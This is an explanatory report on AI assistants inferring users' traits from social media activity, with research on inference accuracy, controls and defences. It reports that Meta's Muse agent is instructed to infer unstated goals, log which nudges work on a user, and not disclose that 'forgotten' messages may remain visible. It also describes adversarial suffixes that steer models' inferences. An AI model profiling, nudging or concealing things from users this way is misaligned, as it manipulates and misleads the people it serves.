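# Should AI assistants use what they can infer from a user's public social media activity?

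## What a public social footprint is and which assistants use it

AI assistants are programs, built on large language models, that answer questions and increasingly carry out tasks such as booking travel or sending email. At least two companies that run social media platforms, Meta and X, let their own assistants draw on what a user does on the platform. Assistants with web search can find some of the same material from outside the platform. An assistant may therefore have a good deal of information about a user that she never typed into the conversation.

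A person's public social footprint is what her social media accounts show publicly: her posts, profile, follows, likes, reposts and replies. How much a stranger can see depends on the platform and her settings. Personalization means changing an answer based on facts or guesses about the user. Much of it is uncontroversial, such as no longer suggesting omelettes to someone who has said she is vegan. The dispute is mostly about inferred traits, which are things a system concludes about a person that she did not state, such as her political leaning, income or health. An answer based on an inferred trait may fit her better, but it may also flatter her, steer her, or rest on a wrong guess that she cannot see.

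Dana, an invented user, posts about marathon training, follows gun-rights accounts and has liked posts from a debt-advice charity. She asks an assistant for a training plan, then whether a gun law reduced deaths, then whether to take a short-term loan. She says nothing about herself in any of these questions.

A single rule for all three questions looks hard to defend. Dana would probably be glad if the training plan took account of the races she has posted about. The number of deaths a gun law prevented doesn't depend on who asks. The loan question is more awkward, because an assistant that guessed Dana was short of money could warn her more firmly about the cost of borrowing, which might be what she needs, or could embarrass her with a conclusion she never invited. The guess may also be wrong, since she might have no debts and simply know someone who works for the charity.

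### From a post to a changed answer

Dana uses the same model as everybody else, but the model's context is different. The context is all the text the model receives before it writes a reply. The system prompt is the part of the context that the company running the assistant writes to tell the model how to behave, and users usually can't see it. Memory is a store of notes that the product keeps between conversations and copies back into the context when they seem relevant.

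So for Dana's likes to affect an answer, something has to carry them into that text. The full chain has five steps:

1. A platform or an assistant collects data. The record shows that Dana liked several posts from a debt-advice charity.
2. A system infers a trait from the data: Dana may have money problems.
3. A system writes a user profile, which is a stored or generated summary of the user. Dana's might read "runner, training for a marathon; supports gun rights; financially stretched".
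4. Software places the user profile in the model's context, ahead of Dana's question.
5. The answer changes. The model gives Dana a different reply about the loan from the one it would have given a stranger.

(A user profile in this sense is different from the profile page that Dana fills in on a social network, with her name, photograph and biography.)

A system doesn't have to keep these steps separate. A company could put Dana's recent posts and likes directly into the context and let the model infer traits as it answers. The effect on Dana might be the same, but she would have no written trait to inspect, correct or delete. Writing the trait down creates a different problem, because hedges tend to get lost in summaries. "Liked several posts" becomes "may have money problems" and then "financially stretched", and a model that reads only the last version can't tell how thin the evidence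 was.

The chain also helps distinguish rules that are easy to confuse. A company could choose not to collect likes. It could collect them but infer nothing about money, infer a trait but keep it out of the context, or put the trait in the context and instruct the model to use it only for some questions. Each rule would protect Dana from something different and make the assistant less useful to her in a different way.

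### What a user states, what a platform observes, what a system infers

Meta AI is the assistant built into Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant*, published in January 2025, describes a user who asks for something fun to do with the family at the weekend. Meta AI might suggest tickets to a country music show at the local arena and a table at a nearby brunch spot. It would base these suggestions on the home location on the user's Facebook profile, recent views of reels (short videos) by country artists, and a memory that the user has a partner and two young children.

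The user stated the home location in a profile. The information about the partner and children comes from the assistant's memory, which Meta fills with details from users' one-to-one chats with the assistant, including details it picks up from context without being asked to remember them. The platform observed the reel views. The system infers that the user likes country music enough to pay for a ticket. That inference could be wrong for ordinary reasons, for instance if a child had been holding the phone.

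People generally know what they have stated, but they are less likely to remember what a platform has observed and may never learn what has been inferred about them. In Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026), Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, finds both correct and incorrect inferences concerning, for different reasons.

The reel views in Meta's example are not part of a public social footprint, because other users cannot see which videos someone has watched, but they affect the answer in the same way a public like would. Products that use public activity generally mix it with activity that only the platform can see. The argument that people gave up their privacy by posting in public, even if sound, could therefore cover only part of the data these assistants use.

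### What Grok and Meta AI draw on

Grok is the assistant built into X (formerly Twitter) and is developed by xAI. X states in the June 2026 version of its Grok help page that it may share a user's data with xAI to personalize Grok's replies. The examples it gives are the user's public profile, public posts, top posts, engagement, "your interests" and past exchanges with Grok. These categories cover nearly all of Dana's footprint. X does not explain what it means by interests. They could be topics the user picked from a menu or topics X worked out from the user's behaviour. In the second case, xAI would receive traits that X had already inferred.

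X treats personalization and training as separate uses with separate settings. Training on public posts adjusts the model for everybody, and Dana's posts would be a very small part of the material. Personalization produces answers meant for Dana, which training does not do by itself. Meta also trains on social media activity. Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* records that Facebook's privacy policy now covers the use of posts, comments and AI chats to develop and improve AI at Meta.

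Meta has widened what Meta AI can draw on in several stages. The January 2025 announcement applied to the United States and Canada. Meta told users there that they could delete the assistant's memories at any time, but it did not mention a way to turn off the use of their Facebook and Instagram activity. The omission doesn't prove that there was no way to do so, though it is odd given that the announcement described the other control. A stand-alone Meta AI app followed in the spring. It could also draw on a user's Facebook or Instagram profile, according to an article that EPIC (2025), a US privacy group, excerpted on its site. EPIC's senior counsel, Calli Schroeder, said in that article that "personalized" in a product description means surveillance.

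Meta (2025) then announced the reverse process, in which it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts, reels and advertisements they see from 16 December 2025. Someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking might start to see hiking groups and advertisements for boots. Together with the January change, this makes a loop possible. A chat about hiking could bring hiking reels into the user's feed, she watches a few because they are there, and those views then count as evidence of an interest in hiking the next time she asks the assistant for ideas. Meta has described both halves of this loop but has not said how strongly either one operates. The loop hardly matters for hiking, but it might matter if it reinforced a guess about someone's money worries.

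In the same announcement, Meta said that when people talk to Meta AI about their politics, health, religion or philosophy, sexual orientation, race or ethnicity, or union membership, it does not use those topics to show them advertisements. This limit would probably cover Dana's question about the gun law but not her question about the loan, because debt is not on the list. In that post, Meta did not extend the limit to how it chooses ordinary content.

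In June 2026 Meta announced in *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026) that it would use people's activity outside its own platforms to shape the feed and AI responses. Other businesses had long sent Meta records of what people do on their websites, such as the games they play and the things they buy, and Meta had used these records to target advertising. It stressed that it was collecting nothing new. The change was to begin in July in the United States and a number of other countries, and eWeek's *Meta AI Expands Use of Business-Shared Data for Personalized Responses* (2026) reported on 30 July that it had begun. Meta gave the example of a person who buys a tent online and then sees more reels about camping. A loan application or a pharmacy order would be more sensitive, and Meta did not list any kinds of purchase that it would keep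 away from the assistant.

Meta also combines information across the profiles that a user has placed in a single Meta Account, according to its *How we use your information across your profiles*. If Dana posted about runs on Instagram, argued about guns on Facebook, and had linked the two profiles, Meta could treat them as one record.

### Muse and its pages about people

Muse goes further than either of these assistants. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026 for people aged 18 and over, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). People downloaded it more than five million times within a month. Muse is an agent, meaning it carries out tasks as well as answering questions. With the user's permission, it can read their email, fill in forms, make purchases and keep working after they close the app.

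Muse can connect to a user's social media, but it is unclear whether it receives a new user's Instagram activity before she has made any choice about access. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives the example of Muse turning a recipe reel saved on Instagram into a grocery list. Hutchinson's *Meta launches Muse personal AI* (2026) reports that Muse will be connected to users' Facebook and Instagram profiles for context, which sounds automatic. But Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* describes Meta's own apps as services that Muse can connect to, with its abilities depending on how much access the user allows, and Meta also emphasizes that people choose the apps.

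Muse's use of its information is much better documented, because Meta lets users open the files that hold Muse's instructions and notes. Karan Joshi, an AI safety researcher, extracted the instructions and shared them with WIRED. According to Tech Times UK's account of WIRED's report, Meta instructs Muse to keep "a page for every person in the user's life", and an hourly process fills the pages. They cover family, friends, colleagues and people the user follows. The headings on a page include Facts, History, The relationship, In common, Open Threads and Strengthening, the last of which holds ideas for improving the relationship, such as conversation starters and dates to remember. Meta also tells Muse to rely only on the evidence it has and to treat an invented detail as worse than a blank. This is a sensible guard against fabrication, but it does less to prevent plausible conclusions drawn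 from little evidence.

TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reported its own analysis of the instructions. It found that the hourly updates cover the user as well as her contacts, and that Muse is instructed to infer her goals, including those she has "not said out loud". Muse also notes which prompts work on her, such as short nudges after 10 p.m. in one example from the instructions. Agents remove names and other identifying details from such lessons, then share them for use across the product. A Meta spokesperson did not dispute the findings and told TIME that Muse remembers what matters to people, including information they choose to share about others, so that it can be helpful.

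Two independent readings of the same instructions, with no denial from Meta, are good evidence of what it designed Muse to do. But they are weaker evidence of what a particular user's files contain, because agents do not always follow their instructions and a page may contain little for a long time.

Muse can have a page about Dana even if she never installs it, if a friend who uses it mentions her in messages that Muse reads. Meta's answer is that users choose what to share about others, but here the friend makes that choice, not Dana.

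Meta has put effort into other protections. Each Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud, and Meta says that it does not pass conversations or data from the machine to its advertising systems. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*, citing WIRED, notes that the company could still technically access the data, although its policy forbids this. Meta has promised a version for later in 2026 in which only the user holds the encryption key, but it was not yet available in early October. Fried (2026), in *Meta needs you to believe it cares about privacy*, adds that Muse lets Meta train its models on a user's interactions unless the user turns this off, and that some of the new protections do not cover people who use Meta AI inside Facebook or Instagram. Encryption of this kind would control who else can read Dana's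 file, but it would not settle what her own assistant should be allowed to conclude from it.

### Looking a person up

An assistant can read someone's posts without a partnership with the platform. X states that Grok can decide whether to search public X posts and the web when it answers a query, and Muse has its own browser. Any assistant with web search could in principle read Dana's posts if she gave it her name or account handle and the platform showed her posts to visitors who have not logged in.

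X and Meta know which account is Dana's because she is logged in to it. An assistant that searches the web has to infer which account is hers, and may retrieve the history of another woman with the same name. X describes Grok's search as a way to bring up-to-date information into its answers, but does not say whether Grok also searches for information about the person asking.

### What a user can switch off

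There are more controls than most users probably realize, and each covers less than its name suggests. Gangwar (2026), in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*, notes that under the June 2026 change, turning off personalization does not stop other businesses from sending a user's data to Meta, or stop Meta from using it to improve its services.

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves | Source |
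|---|---|---|---|
| X: "Grok Personalization" | Use of X data and Grok chats to tailor Grok's replies | Training, which has its own setting | X |
| X: training and fine-tuning setting | Use of public data and Grok chats to train models | Personalization; training on any chat the user rates with a thumbs up or down | X |
| X: protected posts | Public view of posts, their use in training, their appearance in answers to others' queries | Personalization, as far as X's description goes | X |
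| Meta AI: deleting memories | Reuse of details from chats | Use of Facebook and Instagram activity | Meta |
| Meta: "Activity from other businesses" | Use of outside activity to tailor advertisements, feed and AI responses | Collection of that activity | Gangwar |
| Meta: removing a profile from a Meta Account | Further combining of data, within seven days | Data that Meta has already combined | Meta |
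| Muse: "forget" | Use of a specific thing Muse has learned | Possibly the original message, still visible in the chat | TIME |

TIME found a further wrinkle in the last of these. Meta instructs Muse not to tell users that the original message may remain visible.

Most of the settings stop a company from using data to tailor an answer but leave the data in place. Meta used to offer a control called "Your activity off Meta technologies", which let people disconnect their accounts from the records that businesses sent to Meta. Meta withdrew it in the June 2026 change, saying that two settings did similar things. They did overlap, but the withdrawn one was more useful to a user who wanted Meta to hold no link between herself and a purchase.

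The settings are also all-or-nothing. Dana cannot tell Grok to use her running posts but ignore her follows, and neither X nor Meta describes a way for her to see that an assistant has labeled her as short of money. Muse is a partial exception, since a user who finds the file browser can read what it has written about them. TIME doubted that most users know the files exist.

### What nobody outside the companies can see

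In their published descriptions of Grok and Meta AI, X and Meta say which data they use and that replies become more relevant, but not how the data reaches the model. Dana's follows might reach it as a raw list, as a short paragraph about her, as a set of interest labels left over from advertising, or only when a question seems to call for them. The companies also don't say whether they instruct the model, in the system prompt, to leave some traits alone. Muse's instructions and written pages are open to inspection, but it is still unclear how much of a user's Facebook and Instagram activity ends up on those pages.

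The gap affects how much we can conclude from the research. Most experiments on personalization so far have given models a written profile, a chat history or an opinion stated in the conversation, and very few have used real social media accounts. A statement such as "the user supports gun rights" is a much clearer signal than a list of forty followed accounts, three of them about gun rights. A model might ignore those three accounts or read more into them than a careful person would. Only the companies can currently say which kind of signal Dana's assistant receives.

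## What can be inferred from posts, follows and engagement

Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of which conclusions about a person can be drawn from the accounts they follow. It also helps in interpreting the research, where accuracy figures above 80% are common but often less informative than they seem.

### How weak clues add up

Suppose a system is estimating whether Dana is conservative. Half of the users in her country are, so the odds start at 1 to 1. She follows an account that is twice as common among conservatives as among other people. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds by that ratio and makes them 2 to 1. If Dana follows five accounts like this, and the follows are independent clues, the odds become:

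1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 to 1

That is a probability of about 97%. None of the accounts has to be political. They could belong to a country singer or a fishing magazine, provided the twofold difference is real.

Independence means that a conservative who follows one of these accounts is no more likely than other conservatives to follow the next, and that the same holds among everybody else. Real follows are rarely independent. Someone who hunts may follow all five accounts because of the hunting, and platforms recommend accounts similar to the ones a person already follows. In the extreme case, everyone who follows one of the accounts follows all five. The five follows then provide no more evidence than one, and the odds are 2 to 1, or 67%. Most real cases fall between these extremes, so 32 to 1 is usually too high.

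Clues can also partly offset each other. If Dana follows two more accounts, each twice as common among people who are not conservative, the odds that Dana is conservative fall from 32 to 1 to 8 to 1. A user profile that mentions only the supporting clues would not show this drop.

Language models don't carry out this calculation explicitly, and their stated confidence may not match its result. But like any other method, they can't extract more evidence than the clues contain.

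### Why rare traits are hard

The reliability of an inference depends on how common the trait is, as well as on the evidence. Suppose 2% of people have a particular illness, and a test flags 90% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). Among 1,000 people, the test would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 98, so only about 16% of those flagged would have the illness.

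Among 10,000 users, 200 have the trait, and the test flags 180 of them. It also wrongly flags 980 of the 9,800 who do not have it. So of the 1,160 people flagged, roughly 16% have the trait. The odds of having the trait start at 1 to 49, and a flag multiplies them by nine, to 9 to 49. Even the five independent follows from the earlier example would raise the odds only to 32 to 49, a probability of about 40%.

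A single accuracy figure can conceal the problem completely. A system that never flagged anybody would be right about 98% of these users.

The flag is still informative, since a flagged person is about eight times as likely as the average user to have the illness. That might be enough for an advertiser, because showing an advertisement to the wrong person costs very little. An assistant that adjusted its medical answers on the same evidence would do so for five healthy people for every sick one.

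### From likes to language models

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel trained statistical models on people's Facebook likes. The models distinguished gay from straight men with 88% accuracy, African Americans from white Americans with 95%, and Democrats from Republicans with 85%.

These percentages measure how often a model sorts a pair of people correctly. Given one Democrat and one Republican, it identifies which is which 85% of the time. Labeling a single person is a different task, and the results can be far worse when the trait is uncommon, for the reason just given.

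Some of the likes that helped predict a trait had no obvious connection to it. The University of Cambridge reported that liking curly fries was correlated with high IQ, and that liking a page called "That Spider is More Scared Than U Are" was correlated with not smoking. Dana couldn't hide such a trait by being careful about sensitive topics, because she wouldn't know which likes helped predict it.

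Barberá (2015), in *Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together*, used follows on Twitter. He placed ordinary users and political accounts on a single line from left to right, and assumed that people prefer to follow accounts near their own position. In his model:

log-odds that a user follows an account = the account's popularity + the user's interest in politics − γ × (distance between them)²

Here γ is a constant that sets how much distance matters. The popularity and interest terms correct for what a simple count of follows would miss. Following a president is weak evidence about someone's views because so many people do it, and a person who follows dozens of politicians may simply enjoy politics. After accounting for position, popularity and interest, the model treats every follow as independent. This is a more careful version of the assumption behind 32 to 1, but correlated follows could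 still violate it.

Barberá estimated the ideological positions of users in the United States and five European countries. The estimates successfully classified people who state their politics publicly and a sample of users he had matched to party registration records. He chose political accounts with a clear ideological profile because people also cluster on social networks for reasons unrelated to politics.

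Kosinski and Barberá each needed a large dataset to fit a model. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) found in *Beyond Memorization* that language models could infer traits from ordinary text with no special training. In one of their examples, a commuter complained about being stuck waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

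Staab and colleagues tested nine models on 520 real Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. They asked the models to infer eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. Accuracy reached about 85% on the first guess and 95% within three guesses, at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers.

The 85% figure measures how often the model agreed with the researchers' own labels, which they assigned by reading the profiles and could have gotten wrong. They could also label only what they could find, which came to 1,184 of a possible 4,160 labels (eight attributes for each of 520 people). Only 53 of those labels were for income, so the figure doesn't mean that a model can tell the income of 85% of Reddit users. It means that a model can usually work out what a careful person could work out from the same posts.

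### Starting from a username

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave models only X usernames and asked for each person's gender, age group, socioeconomic status and political orientation. GPT-4o, o3 and a small Llama model, all with web browsing, looked up the accounts and never refused. A Mistral model also answered, but mostly incorrectly. When the researchers asked it to explain a choice, it replied that it couldn't access individual accounts.

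The test used two sets of accounts. The first set belonged to 48 invented people, each with 30 posts written by GPT-4o and published over 15 days. X suspended 21 of these accounts, and the remaining 27 were too few for any statistically significant result. The second set was 1,384 real accounts whose owners had described themselves in a 2018 survey. The survey accounts are much better evidence because they had years of ordinary activity and the users themselves supplied the correct answers.

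| Trait | 27 invented accounts | 1,384 survey accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Among the easiest to infer | The most reliable inference |
| Age group | The hardest to infer | o3 more accurate than GPT-4o |
| Socioeconomic status | GPT-4o the most accurate | GPT-4o more accurate than o3 |
| Political orientation | Among the easier traits | The least accurate inference; GPT-4o more accurate than o3 |

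On the survey accounts, GPT-4o and o3 were right more than half the time on every trait, except for o3 on politics. Alizadeh and colleagues describe this as well above chance, which would be 25% for four age groups and 33% for three political or social groups. That comparison is generous because the median age in the original survey was 33 and the "adult" group ran from 25 to 64, so a system that answered "adult" every time would also have been right more than half the time. The class comparison has a similar problem, since the researchers had merged three of the survey's five social classes into "middle class".

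The models had more trouble with the sparse invented accounts, and some of their errors affected certain groups more than others. The two GPT models were less accurate about women's age and socioeconomic status, and the Llama model identified no accounts as female. GPT-4o was worse at recognizing conservatives, while o3 was worse at recognizing liberals. Most of these differences disappeared on the survey accounts, although GPT-4o remained significantly worse at recognizing conservatives. There were only 27 accounts, so the evidence of a bias against people who post little is suggestive at best.

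More worryingly, the models kept answering when they had almost no information. For the suspended accounts, they could see only a name and a picture, yet their guesses about gender and politics were about as accurate as for the live accounts. This suggests that they were relying on names and pictures throughout. If Dana had joined X last week, a system that used a model to infer her politics would probably still have received an answer.

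### Jobs, interests and writing style

Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics*, gave models 50 posts from each of 383 X users and asked for each user's interests and occupation. They ran the occupation test twice, once with broad occupational categories and once with narrower ones. The figures show how often each model was right.

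| Model | Interests | Occupation, 18 broad groups | Occupation, 38 narrower groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76% | 78% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69% | 71% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 68% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 | 31% | 36% | 3% |

Every model did worse with the narrower groups, but an assistant could do more with a more specific conclusion. It might change Dana's training plan if it knew she was a night-shift nurse, but knowing only that she works in health care would do little to help it answer her questions.

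The 383 users were also unusually easy subjects. All were verified, had more than 500 followers and a filled-in biography, and had written at least 200 original posts. Many people like this presumably use X partly for work, so Dana's posts about marathons would probably reveal less about her job than their posts reveal about theirs.

Davoudi and colleagues also tested whether models could identify an author. They gave each model 20 of a person's older posts and asked it which posts in a newer set were by the same person. GPT-4 averaged about 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.93 and 0.95 when the other posts came from random users, but only 0.76 to 0.83 when they covered similar topics.

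An assistant searching the web for Dana's account could in principle use her writing style as a clue. But only one or two accounts out of millions are hers, so even a very small rate of false matches would turn up far more strangers' accounts than hers.

Much simpler tools than language models can also pick up some of these signals. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, trained basic classifiers on more than a million Reddit comments. On a score from 0 to 1, the classifiers improved on always guessing the most common group by about 0.25 for gender and for being from the United States, 0.24 for being under 25, and between 0.20 and 0.23 for four personality traits.

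These gains are modest. With two groups of equal size, always giving the same answer scores 0.33 on this measure and tossing a coin scores 0.50, so a classifier that gains 0.25 over always giving the same answer would score just under 0.6. The researchers had also searched beforehand for the combinations of trait and forum that looked most promising. A single comment contains very little information about its author, and posting histories are revealing mainly because they are long.

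A forum's topic was a poor guide to what people revealed in it. A forum for people with the ISTP personality type was among the weaker ones for prediction. Forums about money were among the strongest, possibly because people asking for financial advice mention their age, family and job. People who try to protect their privacy by avoiding sensitive subjects might therefore overlook the posts that reveal more about them.

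### Tracing a guess back to particular posts

A user who disagrees with a conclusion about her would want to know which posts it came from. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records this. It reads a person's posts one at a time, notes details such as a part-time job or worries about rent, and links them in a network, with each detail pointing back to its post. When the system infers a trait, it cites the details it used, and software follows the pointers to the original text.

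One system inferred age and sex from the real Reddit histories of 208 people, comprising 93,591 comments, after removal of comments in which people directly stated their age or sex. It was right about sex 88.5% of the time and about age 81% of the time, counting an age range as right if it contained the correct age. On a separate set of invented histories covering eight attributes, it scored 86.7%, about two points below the method of Staab and colleagues.

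For a typical inference from the real histories, the system cited only about 3% of a person's posts. To check that these posts mattered, Khan and colleagues took 30 people the system had been right about, deleted the cited posts and ran it again. Accuracy fell from 100% to 73%. When they instead deleted the same number of posts at random, it fell to 88%, so part of the drop came from rerunning the system on a changed history, and the cited posts account for the other 15 points. The test shows that the cited posts matter, but also that deleting the most revealing posts often fails to prevent the inference, because other posts carry the same information.

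One invented user had written about budgeting, part-time work and being a student, and the system inferred a low income. After the researchers deleted the posts it had cited, it inferred a medium income instead of treating the income as unknown.

Records like these would help when hedges get lost in summaries. If the words "financially stretched" in Dana's user profile linked to a few likes, both she and the assistant could see how thin the evidence was. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the same network would help someone who wanted to profile her.

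### Right on average, wrong about Dana

The loan question depends on income, which is among the harder traits to infer. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their likes and status updates. The predictions correlated with actual income at up to 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

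This signal is useful to a company looking at thousands of people but weak for judging one person. A correlation of 0.43 accounts for about 18% of the variation in income. If predictions and incomes both follow roughly bell-shaped curves, the system could correctly identify which of two people earns more about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Predictions of personality are about as strong. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarizes a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, which found correlations between 0.29 and 0.40 for the five standard personality traits.

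An advertiser's mistakes are spread over many people, each of whom sees a few irrelevant advertisements. But an assistant that has wrongly recorded Dana as short of money will repeat the mistake every time she asks about loans, rent or holidays, however accurate it is about other users.

It is also unclear how well language models infer anything from likes. The language-model experiments described so far relied mainly on text, and only Alizadeh and colleagues varied whom an account followed. The evidence on likes comes from statistical models trained for that purpose. The language models in the text experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Current ones are probably better at detecting clues, but that can't help where the clues are missing.

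### Political labels in X's code

X itself has built software that can make one such inference. It has published much of the code that chooses posts for its "For You" feed, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the version released in 2025. They found a component that, when switched on, attaches 13 annotations from Grok to every post being considered for the feed. One annotation gives the post's political inclination, with values including left, right and neutral.

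The label describes a post rather than its author, but anyone who collected the labels on one person's posts could make a fair guess at her politics. The code also includes a step that counts how many left, right and neutral posts X has shown for each feed request and logs the counts with the viewer's user ID. These logs could therefore record the political leaning of what someone reads, even if she never posts. Bekavac and Mayer consider that inferring the political leaning of identifiable users' posts comes close to processing the data that European law protects most strictly.

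There are several reasons for caution about what X does with the labels:

- A comment in the code states that the label is "used only for metrics tracking" and does not affect recommendations. The auditors found nothing in the release that contradicts this.
- The Grok annotations and the logging are both off by default in the published code. X sets the values it actually uses elsewhere, so outsiders can't tell whether either one is running.
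- The release doesn't include the instructions that Grok receives or any definition of left and right, so nobody outside can check how accurate the labels are.
- X published a rewritten version of its code in January 2026, which the audit does not cover.

The audit also doesn't link the labels to the Grok assistant's answers, so it provides no evidence that Dana's assistant receives the labels. It does provide good evidence that X can label posts by their politics on a very large scale.

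An older part of the same code sorts some 20 million accounts into about 145,000 communities, and X uses the similarity between users and posts to find and rank content. The release includes no explanation of what any of the communities mean. So an inference can affect what Dana sees even if it isn't written down anywhere as a phrase like "supports gun rights". She might just belong to a numbered group whose members tend to like similar things, which would be hard for her to inspect or dispute.

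### Defences

Removing names and addresses from posts is not enough to hide the writer's personal attributes. Staab and colleagues ran text through commercial anonymization tools and found that models could still infer many attributes from remaining clues, such as regional slang.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, 2026) went further and rewrote the posts. One model tries to infer a trait and explains its reasoning, another rewrites the passages that revealed the trait, and the process repeats. A post about waiting for a hook turn might become one about waiting at a junction. On a set of invented comments, this cut GPT-4o's accuracy at inferring traits from 71% to about 27%. A model acting as judge scored the rewritten text about 87 out of 100 for readability and faithfulness to the original when GPT-4o did the rewriting,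 and 81 when the older GPT-3.5 did.

The protection varied greatly from one trait to another. These figures are for an older open model, Llama 2, trying to infer traits from invented text:

| Trait | Accuracy on original text | Accuracy after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 74% | 7% |
| Place of birth | 84% | 15% |
| Occupation | 51% | 17% |
| Relationship status | 57% | 29% |
| Gender | 79% | 53% |
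| Age | 36% | 24% |
| Income | 51% | 41% |
| Education | 16% | 15% |

Accuracy for location probably dropped so much because place names and local expressions are easy to replace. The 53% for gender is close to chance, so the rewriting had removed most of the signal. Accuracy for education barely changed, but it was already low. For income, it fell by only ten points. The researchers point out that when a trait has only a few possible values, an attacker can still collect usable guesses from anonymized text. The method would therefore give only limited protection to Dana's income, which may be what she most wants to hide.

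Yan and colleagues also used a search program to find a short string of text that, added to the end of a post, makes a model refuse to infer anything from it. Accuracy fell below 7% on four open models. A model that follows instructions very closely tended to answer anyway, so they searched for text that would lead it to the wrong answer instead. Both techniques require access to a model's internal probabilities, which companies such as OpenAI and Google don't provide in full. The added text would also be visible to Dana's followers, and a platform could presumably remove it before passing her posts to an assistant.

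A more basic limitation is that rewriting only works on text. Dana can't rephrase a follow, a like or the record of which videos she has watched. She can undo a follow or a like or, on some platforms, hide it, but either way the platform becomes less useful to her.

The companies that run assistants have more options. Alizadeh and colleagues recommend that they block profiling of social media accounts in consumer products but keep it available for approved research. A block on direct requests would be fairly easy to build, and would stop a stranger from learning Dana's politics by asking an assistant. It would be less effective when the assistant already has her posts in its context. If someone asks for a budget that suits her, the model may infer her income while answering, even though the request doesn't mention it.

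## What users gain from tailored answers and how they react to them

The right answer to many requests depends on who is asking. A budget that ignores income is of little use, so an assistant that estimates a user's income may be giving her what she wanted. An explanation of compound interest that suits an accountant would probably confuse a fourteen-year-old, and a recipe doesn't help someone who is allergic to many of its ingredients.

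Personalization also saves users effort. A user who has mentioned that she works nights and has a bad knee doesn't have to repeat it every time she wants advice. Given her job and samples of her writing, an assistant can also choose examples from her work and match her reading level.

The people with the most to gain from tailored answers may be those who can't easily say what they need, because an assistant that used only what people told it would help them least. A new runner may not mention how far she already runs each week because she doesn't know that a training plan should depend on it. Someone who types slowly or is writing in a second language may leave out nearly everything. Someone in debt may be too embarrassed to mention it, even when she is asking about a loan.

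Many users want tailored answers. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared what 530 people wanted from AI in 2023 and in 2025. The share who wanted personalized guidance rose from 42% to 50%, and no other kind of request became significantly more common.

### Do people prefer personalized answers?

The same 530 people, from 52 countries, also talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. One was a standard Llama model, and another was a Llama model with a profile of the participant in its prompt. Kirk and colleagues had fine-tuned (further trained) the other two on ratings of chatbot answers that these participants and others gave in 2023. One learned only from the pooled ratings, while the other also learned each person's preferences.

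| Model | Chosen as best after one answer | Rating out of 100, compared with the standard model | Weekly price people would pay, compared with the standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.0% | – | – |
| Profile in the prompt | 17.7% | 3.6 lower | $0.22 less |
| Fine-tuned on everybody's ratings | 28.5% | 4.3 higher | $0.33 more |
| Fine-tuned to the individual | 31.8% | 5.8 higher | $0.43 more |

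Most of the improvement came from learning what people in general like. Learning about the individual added only about 1.5 points.

The model given a profile did worst, although Kirk and colleagues describe this as the usual method in commercial products. But its answers were the shortest, and people preferred longer ones. After adjustment for length, people were no longer significantly less likely to pick it first than to pick the standard model. The Llama models were also small or fairly old, and current models would probably make better use of a profile. The result is good evidence that adding a profile doesn't automatically improve answers, but only weak evidence that it makes them worse.

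Participants rated answers almost five points higher for each extra point of specificity on a ten-point scale, which ran from generic platitudes to concrete, tailored content. They also gave higher ratings for flattery and agreement, which are harder to count as benefits.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found even less benefit in a five-day trial at Google DeepMind. Each day, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes discussing relationships with an assistant. Some had an assistant that knew nothing about them, some had one with summaries of their earlier sessions, and some had one with a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in beforehand. People noticed the personalization but didn't rate the personalized assistants as more useful, competent or appropriate.

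The topic may partly explain this. People discussing a relationship for 15 minutes supply most of the relevant facts themselves, so a profile adds little. It might help more with a one-line question. Each participant also used only one version and had nothing to compare it with, unlike the participants in *PRISM-X*.

### How well models pick up unstated preferences

Both experiments relied mainly on things people had deliberately told the researchers. Inferring unstated preferences is harder. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) simulated conversations with 1,000 invented users who revealed their preferences in passing, for example by asking for help with an email that mentioned a favourite food. Leading models of the time gave an answer that suited the user's preferences only 37–48% of the time. Random guessing would have been right on 25% of the multiple-choice questions.

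The models did best when a preference matched a stereotype of the user (49%) and much worse when it went against one (33%). They were worst at telling other people's preferences from the user's own (18%). A user might paste in a friend's message, for instance, and the model would attribute the friend's tastes to the user. Similar mistakes are easy to make with social media, since people repost things for friends and like photographs of holidays they would not want to take themselves.

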